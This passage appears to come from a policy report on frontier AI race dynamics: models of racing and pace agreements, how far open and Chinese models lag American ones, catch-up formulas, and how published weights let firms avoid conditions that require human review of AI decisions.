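In Gan's model, each new laboratory brings its own computing power, so the industry's total grows with every entrant. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources divided among the firms. Each firm splits its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, and the race becomes faster and more dangerous. A fixed pool is probably the better description over a year or two, because chip factories can't expand much in that time. Over a longer period, a new developer can bring chips that nobody would otherwise have made.

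In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, they race even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explains in an account by the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. When many firms compete, a developer's warnings about extinction therefore don't indicate that it will stop, but it could sincerely support a rule that slows every firm, including itself.

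This complicates pace agreements that cap computing power. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they raise or lower the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make the outcome safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A cap that helps when nine firms are competing could therefore do harm when there are only two. The researchers are also more hopeful than Gan about leading by example. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down, and all of them can end up better off.

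### Races with people and with language models

Two experiments from 2026 put players into a simplified AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched people in pairs. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The player in front won a prize but could then lose everything. The chance of this setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The players' choice between care and speed is closer to the one parties face under an oversight agreement than under a pace agreement, although the players had no agreement to keep.

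The data did not support the researchers' prediction that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or their prediction that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The researchers also analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, but this analysis deserves less confidence because they had not planned it. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 80% higher odds of doing the same. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, though this result was statistically fragile.

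If people do respond mainly to what a rival has just done, a larger group gives each player more rivals who might provoke them. Suppose each player has a 10% chance per round of choosing Unsafe without provocation. A careful player with one rival faces such a move in 10% of rounds, while one with four rivals faces at least one in 34% of rounds. But the experiment had only two players per race, so it doesn't show whether people react as strongly to one of four rivals choosing Unsafe as they do to a sole opponent.

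*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as five players, all of them language models. In races among copies of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, the share of Unsafe choices was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the shares were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's share rose steadily as the group grew.

Group size may still matter. Pham and colleagues say they can't isolate its effect, because the payoffs, the number of opponents and the length of the instructions all changed with it. Under their payoff formula, a player in a group where everyone chooses Safe earns 0.33 a round with three players, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. Each model also played only ten races for each combination of group size and risk level.

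Such models also probably do not understand the game. When the researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling a model to have a bold personality instead of a cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. For now, these races are better evidence of how prompts affect models than of how rival companies behave.

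### Sharing a danger as well as a profit

Cartels have to stay secret, and every additional member is another potential informer. Idowu and colleagues note that collusion thrives where outside monitoring is weak, and that authorities break it up by rewarding whoever confesses first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. In an open agreement on human control, a larger group has an advantage in this respect, because informers would help to enforce the terms. Outside auditors could also work for the parties instead of against them.

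The more important difference is that developers may harm themselves by competing. In the earlier example, review lowers a developer's own payoff by 2, and each developer that drops it lowers everyone's payoff by 1. For other group sizes, the rule for repeated play gives the lowest δ at which such a promise holds. That δ depends on whether each newcomer adds damage of its own or each developer causes a share of a fixed total, which here is 5 if all of them drop review.

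| Parties | Price cartel | Each party adds damage of 1 | The parties divide a total damage of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Nothing to gain from an agreement | No agreement needed |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

In the middle column, larger groups find it easier to keep their promise. A developer always gains 1 by cheating, but the collapse that follows gets worse with each added member. With ten developers, each would fall from 8 to 0. In the last column, each developer loses the same amount in the collapse whatever the group's size, but bears less of the damage it causes as the group grows, so the promise becomes harder to keep. Frontier developers are probably between these two cases. Each trains its own models and can lose control of them independently, which adds danger, but they share many methods and weaknesses.

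Competition for customers weakens this advantage and makes the developers more like a cartel, because it increases what each can gain by dropping review. If a developer that drops review also takes business worth 1 from each of the other four, it gains 5 instead of 1, and the lowest δ for five developers rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

Some economists doubt that a shared danger restrains anyone. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) argues that recklessness persists when a risky technology strongly favours the most reckless competitor, even if every competitor fears being wiped out far more than it values winning. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race between two states and finds that a catastrophe that would strike both doesn't affect either state's decision. If a state expects to suffer the same catastrophe whoever triggers it, the danger gives it no reason to let the other go first. Repeated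 play can't help either, because nobody can punish a breach after a catastrophe or after one side has won for good.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because the firms in their model can slow down, watch each other and resume at any time. Two firms advance their capabilities while safety improves at its own fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, mutual racing is no longer stable, because even a selfish leader would rather wait for safety to catch up.

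Their formula gives the level of risk above which waiting is worthwhile. If racing together raises each firm's profits by 10% a year and safety advances half as fast as firms can, keeping pace with safety still gives them growth of 5% a year. Both firms then prefer to keep pace with safety if racing would carry a risk of disaster above roughly 5% a year. At the middling level, an agreement could work just by assuring each firm that the other will wait. Hidden progress makes waiting harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

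Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and a leader with more rivals may be less willing to pause. Its pause lowers the risk only while nobody overtakes it, so if eight others are close behind, all eight must also be willing to stop. A large group is therefore most workable when every member fears the same disaster, adds to its likelihood and can see what the others are doing. Nine frontier developers might meet the first two conditions for a limit on pace or on AI R&D automation. A group of nine banks that promised to keep people in charge of lending decisions would not, because most of the harm from a bad decision falls on one bank and its customers. Like a cartel, the banks would keep their agreement only if each expected to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it.

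## How long could developers who hold back stay ahead of those who do not?

In 2026 the best Chinese and openly released models trailed the best American ones by four to eight months on most measures. If the leading developers stopped completely, they might stay ahead of those outside the agreement for longer than that, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If they only slowed down, as they would if people had to review their AI research, they could stay ahead longer still, provided they kept moving at least as fast as the followers could on their own.

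### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. For each day in a period, Epoch AI finds the best open model on its capabilities index and checks when the leading model last scored about the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from a newer index of cyber skills.

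Other estimates compare China with the United States. They overlap with the open-weight estimates because the best open models are now Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, and looked for American models with similar scores.

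| Who trails whom | Test | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| Open models behind closed | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
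| Open models behind closed | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American | General capability | Since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | General capability | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 behind American models | General capability | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |

Open models fell slightly further behind closed ones on Epoch AI's general index but gained ground on AISI's hacking tests. AISI's newest range combines results from two kinds of test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, but in the long network attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Long tasks probably matter more here, though, because an AI system that can work for hours without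 help gives a company more reason to drop human review.

### Why the real lag may be longer or shorter

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how the release of Kimi K3 startled Silicon Valley. The model beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. It was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whereas Epoch AI's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a set of hard mathematics problems.

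The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six. A third method converts the gap in scores into time. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a lag of seven months.

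Percentages are even less informative. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. Such a small percentage doesn't show that the gap is negligible, since 8 points on Epoch AI's index are also only about 5% of the leader's score.

Two things suggest that the published lags are too short. First, developers can train their models to do well on well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Second, leading companies have new models before they announce them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

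A lag measured on past models can also miss a recent jump by the leader. Chinese developers may have taken five months to match an older American model and still need longer to match the newest one. According to scaling01's projections, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced, while Chinese models as a whole would take 11 months if they followed their trend.

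Other errors make followers look worse than they are. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poorly configured host can lower the score. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

These lags describe what the best models can do, so they are most relevant to a pace agreement. Under an oversight agreement, a rival can drop human review today and use a weaker model that is good enough for the job and may be much cheaper. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

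### Where a follower's progress comes from

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Published papers are the most open form of diffusion. Rivals also learn from a successful product which approach is worth trying. Engineers take know-how with them when they change employers, and thieves may copy code or the model itself.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, or has the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, as scaling01 notes, but how much they helped is unknown. Since about August to October 2025, Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American developers, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that it is easier to follow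 a known path than to find one, or that developers can aim their training at what a popular index measures. The comparison is also selective, because scaling01 chose the two Chinese laboratories that improved fastest.

When a leader stops, a follower can continue its own research but gradually runs out of the leader's work to copy. How much the follower slows therefore depends on how much of its progress came from copying.

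### If the leader stops

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for catch-up time, the number of months a follower needs to draw level with a leader that has stopped. Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap. If the gap is *G*, the follower advances by *a* + *δG* each month.

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed, quickly at first and then more slowly because δG falls along with G. If the gap was G₀ at the start, it reaches zero after

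T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing T* by that lag gives

T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

Gan takes a lag of about six months and a catch-up time of about twelve months from the AI Futures Project. The catch-up time is then twice the lag, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion therefore supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress, and δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 13% of the gap each month.

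One unit here is the progress the leader used to make in a month. The gap starts at 6 units, and the follower initially advances 1 unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

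However, the twelve-month figure is a judgement by forecasters, and Gan infers the 80% from it instead of measuring diffusion. For the same six-month lag, the formula would give a catch-up time of 8.3 months if diffusion supplied only half of the follower's progress, and six months if it supplied none.

Gan also keeps δ constant, although stopping could raise or lower it. Researchers who want to keep building more capable models might leave for a follower and take what they know with them. But a leader that releases nothing new gives its rivals no better answers to train on.

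The greatest threat to the leaders' position may be a follower that hardly needs to copy them. In a fuller version of Gan's model, where computing power grows and better models speed up research, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even with no diffusion. Google and Meta resemble this follower more than any Chinese developer does. In late May 2026, Google was about three points behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index and Meta about four, or roughly two to four months at the frontier's recent rate. The gaps were wider in the June data, at six or seven points. If only OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, another American developer would therefore probably be the first to overtake them.

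### If the leader only slows down

Human review slows a leader without stopping it, so an oversight agreement depends most on what Gan calls the overtaking threshold. Suppose the leader continues at a steady speed, ν. Each month the leader adds ν to the gap, while the follower removes a through its own research and δG through diffusion. The gap therefore settles at

G* = (ν − a)/δ

If ν is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes the leader. The leader only has to match the pace of the follower's own research, because the follower gains nothing from diffusion once the gap closes. In the worked example, a is 0.2, so the leader could slow to about a fifth of its former speed and stay in front.

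| Leader's speed under review | Gap settles at | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 4.1 | 9.8 months |
| 0.50 | 2.2 | 6.8 months |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 months |
| 0.10 | Follower overtakes after 16 months | – |

If review halved a developer's research speed, the developer would lose nearly two thirds of its lead but remain ahead. At a quarter speed it would also remain ahead, but by so little that another delay could put it behind. The table covers review of AI research. Review of hiring or spending would slow model development much less.

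In the fuller version, a leader that would use half its computing power for capability research at full speed can cut that share to about 0.86% and keep its lead. Under the common rule in Gan's earlier model, three laboratories would use only 0.06%, so a foreign follower outside the rule would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

The threshold also rises if the follower's own research speeds up, because reviewers' reading speed is limited. Suppose that review holds the leader at a speed of 0.5, while the follower's own research starts at 0.2 and doubles every year, the growth rate of research capacity in Gan's calibration. The follower's own research would match the leader's speed after about 16 months, and the follower would overtake the leader after about 23 months. The leader would stay ahead for longer if reviewers also became faster or if followers accepted review themselves.

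The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan simulates a rule that makes a developer use an older model for its research, much like the waiting period that Amodei proposes. Without a foreign rival, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a rival racing at full speed, it raises the global probability from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up, having done less safety research. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan assumes that the danger ends as soon as either country finishes. Even so, a rule that reduces the risk from one developer could increase the global risk if a close follower ignored it.

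### What a new competitor needs

Restraint could also draw new companies into the race. They would need chips, money and experienced staff. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher after training with about 1% as many operations.

Training Grok 4 cost about $700 million and training Kimi K2.5 about $8 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and neither estimate includes failed experiments, salaries or the chips that serve customers. But money alone is unlikely to keep newcomers out. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, about 400 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

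Experienced researchers may be scarcer. xAI recruited its founding team from established laboratories in 2023 and matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index about two years later. A newcomer with less money or a less experienced team would probably take longer.

If the leading developers hold back, a newcomer has more to gain and less catching up to do. Firms that find human review too slow or expensive become its potential customers. If the best models keep gaining 14 points a year, a company that needs two years to build its first frontier model must aim 28 points above today's best. If the leading developers halve their speed, it must aim only 14 points above. A cap on training could also leave rented chips idle, which the newcomer could use unless the suppliers refused to serve it.

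Catching up is easier than pulling ahead, though. Once a newcomer reaches the frontier, it has little left to copy and must pay for original research, so its costs are likely to be closer to Grok 4's than to Kimi K2.5's.

### Can the leaders lengthen their lead?

A coalition could slow its followers by restricting their access to chips or by making its own work harder to copy. Gan estimates how much each measure would lengthen a twelve-month catch-up time.

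| Measure | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months |

These gains are modest, and Gan leaves out what the measures would cost and whether they are feasible. In his model, a developer has to quadruple its research computing power to double its speed. Slowing the follower by 25% would therefore require cutting its research computing power by 44%, and would gain the leader only six weeks.

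The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have far less computing power, but their models have at times come within four months of the American frontier and have never fallen more than 14 months behind. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls, so its length does not show that they failed. The controls may also have effects that benchmarks don't measure because, as scaling01 points out, chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast. A follower with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could put only about a tenth as many AI researchers to work. However, controls on exports to China do not slow an American developer that refuses to join an agreement.

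Developers can make copying harder by blocking customers who collect answers in bulk, guarding their models against theft, publishing less or keeping their best models private, though keeping a model private costs them the revenue from it. American developers already restrict what their public models will do in hacking, which offers a weak test of whether such measures work. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. Distillation can draw only on the answers a model gives, so a developer would learn little about hacking from a model that refuses to help with it. But CAISI based Kimi K3's hacking score on a single benchmark of 41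 tasks, and Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking.

Both measures can provoke the rivals who would have to consent to an agreement. Beijing has already limited imports of Nvidia chips to favour Chinese manufacturers, and a country that expects to lose access to foreign models and methods has more reason to invest in its own research. In the simple version of Gan's model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, but it falls back to 12 if the follower responds by making its own research 60% faster. The follower's own research would then run at 0.33 instead of 0.2, so a leader that human review had slowed to a quarter of its former speed would no longer stay ahead.

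## What do openly released models do to an agreement on human control?

If a developer behind the leaders publishes its model's weights instead of just competing with a private model, any company with suitable hardware can run the model. That includes the customers whose use of AI an oversight agreement may be meant to govern.

### What a developer can require of its customers

A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send it requests, so the developer can attach conditions to its use. The mildest condition is a default setting, such as one that makes an AI agent pause for confirmation before it moves money or deletes files. Many customers never change a default, but customers in a hurry will turn off a setting that slows them down.

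Terms of use can require, for example, that a person make any decision to refuse an insurance claim. The software can't observe whether the customer complies, so the developer has to find out about violations some other way. A developer can also build approval into the service, so that a payment goes through only after a named employee confirms it. This is harder to evade, although the employee may confirm everything without reading it.

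A developer can enforce the other conditions by threatening to cut off access. It can close a customer's account, or choose its customers from the start. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. By controlling access, a few developers could set a norm for thousands of firms, but they would also gain a great deal of power.

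### Why published weights escape these conditions

Someone who downloads an open model's weights can run a private copy. They can change its defaults, leave out any approval step and retrain it to remove behaviors such as refusing certain requests. They don't need an account with the developer, so the developer can't cut off their access.

An openly released model may still carry a licence. Moonshot lets ordinary users run Kimi K3.1 Pro freely but requires very large operators to reach a separate agreement, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*. A licence could also require human review, but to enforce that term Moonshot would have to discover the violation and sue, possibly abroad, and the violator's copy would keep working in the meantime.

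Hardware requirements exclude individuals more than companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 1.56-terabyte download and needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia chips, which many medium-sized firms could buy or rent. Firms that rent are easier for an agreement to cover, because it could require cloud companies to impose the same conditions on open models they host.

The developer can't recall a release either. If Moonshot deleted its files tomorrow, everyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy and could post it elsewhere. People also build new models from old ones. By March 2026, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can replace the model for all its customers at once, but the publisher of an open model can only offer a better version and hope that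 people adopt it.

Each open release permanently raises the level of capability that people can use without a developer's conditions. A published model falls behind the most capable models as it ages, but it can still do the work it already does well, such as sorting invoices.

### When does it pay a customer to switch?

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a month with a closed model that costs $0.30 a claim. The model gets 2% of claims wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer $50, so mistakes add $1.00 to the average claim. A human reviewer costs $2 a claim and catches half the mistakes. Reviewing a claim thus costs $2 and saves $0.50. If the provider requires a person to sign off a share *q* of the claims, the average claim costs

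1.30 + 1.50*q* dollars

The insurer could instead run an open model that is several months behind. Moonshot charged a third as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), so let the open model cost $0.10 a claim. Engineers and maintenance add $20,000 a month, or $0.20 a claim. If the model gets 4% of claims wrong, mistakes add another $2.00 a claim. The total is $2.30 a claim without review, and switching saves money if *q* is more than two thirds.

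| Claims the open model gets wrong | Cost per claim after switching | Largest share the provider can require people to review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.30 | 0% |
| 3% | $1.80 | 33% |
| 4% | $2.30 | 67% |
| 5% | $2.80 | 100% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the coalition's influence over customers comes from the closed model being more accurate than the open one. In the top row the two models are equally accurate, and the provider can't require any review that the insurer wouldn't choose for itself. For each percentage point that the open model's error rate rises above the closed model's, the provider can require review of another third of the claims.

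Requiring too much review is worse than requiring too little. When the insurer reviews two thirds of claims, it leaves mistakes uncorrected in 1.3% of claims. If the provider raises the requirement slightly and the insurer leaves, that figure rises to 4%, because the insurer now uses a worse model and nobody checks its decisions.

Open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, which matters here only to the extent that it causes mistakes in a particular job. The lag may make hardly any difference in routine work, but it can make a large one in demanding work. CafeF reports that on GDPx, a set of tasks in fields such as finance and law, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12%, DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash 5.4% and Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 2.7%. A coalition could therefore impose stricter conditions on difficult professional work than on routine work such as claims handling.

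The insurer's decision also depends on how much a mistake costs it. If that cost falls from $50 to $20, the insurer leaves once the provider requires review of more than 22% of claims. If it rises to $150, the insurer stays even if people must review every claim. But when the insurer wrongly refuses a valid claim, most of the loss may fall on the policyholder, so a provider's conditions are weakest where people other than its customer most need protection.

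Large customers would probably leave first. An insurer with only 10,000 claims a month would pay $2 a claim for the same engineers, so it would rather accept full review than switch. It might still leave if a hosting company ran the open model for many small customers and split the cost among them.

### Who publishes weights, and why

Most of the strongest open models in late 2026 are Chinese. Reports by CafeF and by Ding and Anderson describe the recent releases of five of the six developers below, and *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) covers the sixth.

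| Developer | Recent model | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Full weights, on 4 November |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Weights, in August, after a security review |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Weights |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash | Only the base version, before training as a chatbot |
| Tencent | Hy4 | A promise of weights, without a date |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | No weights for the flagship |

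The phone maker Xiaomi and France's Mistral also publish weights. Meta's Llama models were once the standard choice, but Brookings notes that Qwen is now more popular. Google and OpenAI publish smaller models and keep their best ones closed.

Free models attract users who may later pay for support, integration or cloud services. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that open releases help Chinese start-ups find investors and staff, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve many customers while training the next model. A developer that couldn't serve those customers anyway gives up less revenue by publishing its model. The Chinese state also gains, because foreign companies come to depend on Chinese technology and the low prices hurt American rivals. Luong leaves open whether China favors openness as a strategy or out of necessity.

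If developers publish their models' weights in large part because they are short of chips, they may publish less as they acquire more computing power. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and plans a huge expansion of its data centres, fits this pattern. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without weights, unlike its earlier flagships, though it promised to make smaller versions available, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Security is another possible reason to publish less. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot scaled down their newest models' ability to attack computer systems. This may not achieve much, because Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking data and still produced a model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark.

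The Chinese government is also taking more interest in restricting its companies' models. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, two ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of leading models. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

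China's draft export controls still leave developers a lot of room to publish models openly. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and open-source releases may qualify for automatic authorisation, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, describes the procedure as "immediate approval upon filing". In early December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still treated the rules as a proposal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads them as a sign that Beijing could stop open releases but has not chosen to. Webster thinks Beijing might change its mind because of the risk that hacking poses to China's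 own interests.

### Could complete openness end the race?

Releasing models openly gives a developer less control over its customers, but it might also remove developers' reason to race one another. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a laboratory that delays alone by a month reduces the danger by V/N, but it loses r because its money arrives later, and it also loses part of its chance at the prize.

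Now suppose every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. They all work from the same findings, so a discovery by one brings every laboratory closer to the finish. No laboratory can get ahead, so none loses by falling behind, and each of the N laboratories has a 1/N chance of winning the prize however much research it does.

Sharing also changes how each laboratory weighs the danger. When one of N laboratories cuts its research, the shared frontier slows by only 1/N as much as if all of them had made the cut. The cut that used to delay one laboratory by a month now delays all of them by 1/N of a month. The danger falls by V/N, as before, but the cost of waiting is now only r/N. The laboratory accepts the delay if

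V/N ≥ r/N, or V ≥ r

This is the same condition as under a common rule that binds every laboratory, so with Gan's illustrative inputs for three laboratories, the probability of catastrophe falls to the same 6%. If the prize stopped rewarding speed but the laboratories kept separate frontiers, the probability would be 12%, so sharing the frontier itself lowers the risk.

Gan identifies three ways in which actual releases differ from this ideal. First, they come late, which restores part of the contest. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service for 12 days before it published the weights. At Gan's value for κ, a 12-day head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by only about 3%, but keeping a discovery secret for six months raises them by 57%.

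Laboratories also keep much of their research private. Those that release weights usually withhold the training data and code, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. A rival can use the finished model without learning everything that went into it, so each laboratory can still gain an advantage from what it withholds. Gan's model doesn't account for published findings reaching foreign competitors. If those competitors publish nothing in return, they can combine the shared findings with their own and move ahead.

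The result is also only about pace. Full publication could slow the race among developers while giving every bank and insurer a frontier model without conditions.

### What an agreement could do about open models

The coalition could invite the developers that publish weights to join and ask them to withhold their strongest models, or at least release them later. This addresses the source of the problem, but a single refusal may defeat it, since one good open model is enough for every customer in the world. A developer that refuses can also win more attention and business as the others hold back more. Supporters can reply that the coalition needn't persuade each company separately. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so one government could commit most of the important publishers to the agreement. The coalition could also offer publishers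 computing power to serve customers directly, which would weaken a main reason for publishing. Neither step would bind Mistral or a newcomer in another country.

A narrower rule would restrict only releases above a threshold and leave smaller models free for research and business. China's draft shows how hard it is to set that threshold. It covers models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank in the global top ten on certain measures. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it. Four had passed the second, but a developer can design its next model to stay just below it. Ranking bodies disagree about which models are in the top ten. The exemption for published technology also gives developers a reason to release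 large models before the rules take effect.

Even a well-chosen threshold would not stop an insurer from using a weaker model that handles claims well enough. Defenders of the threshold can answer that it needn't prevent every switch to be useful. If the rule keeps the open model's error rate at 4% instead of 3%, providers in the example can require review of twice as many claims. Also, under the Chinese draft, running a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, but customers abroad could use it through the developer's online service without an export licence. The developer could then still set conditions and withdraw access.

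A state could instead accept open models and regulate what firms do with them. It could require insurers to have a person review a set share of claims, whichever model they use. Insurers could then not avoid the review by switching to an open model. If the law required review of every claim in the example, the closed model would cost the insurer $2.80 a claim and the open one $3.30, so the insurer would have no reason to switch.

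Such a law does little against people who already ignore the law. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. It also can't bind a foreign competitor that serves the same market from a country without the rule. But the pressure to drop human review comes mostly from commercial rivalry, and the firms involved have licences, offices and assets that a regulator can reach. A state can inspect their records and fine them, which gives it more power over a user of open weights than the model's developer has. For insurance, lending and hiring, regulating use therefore looks more promising than keeping models private. For hacking, where the user hides and the damage may be irreversible, the case for limiting release is stronger, because a state can't retrieve the weights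 afterwards.

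## Why is a promise to keep humans in the loop hard to check?

A state that makes insurers review claims, or a coalition that makes its members review AI research, has to find out whether anyone does the reviewing. Keeping a human "in the loop" usually means requiring a person's approval. That leaves a record, but it's hard to tell from the record how carefully the person looked.

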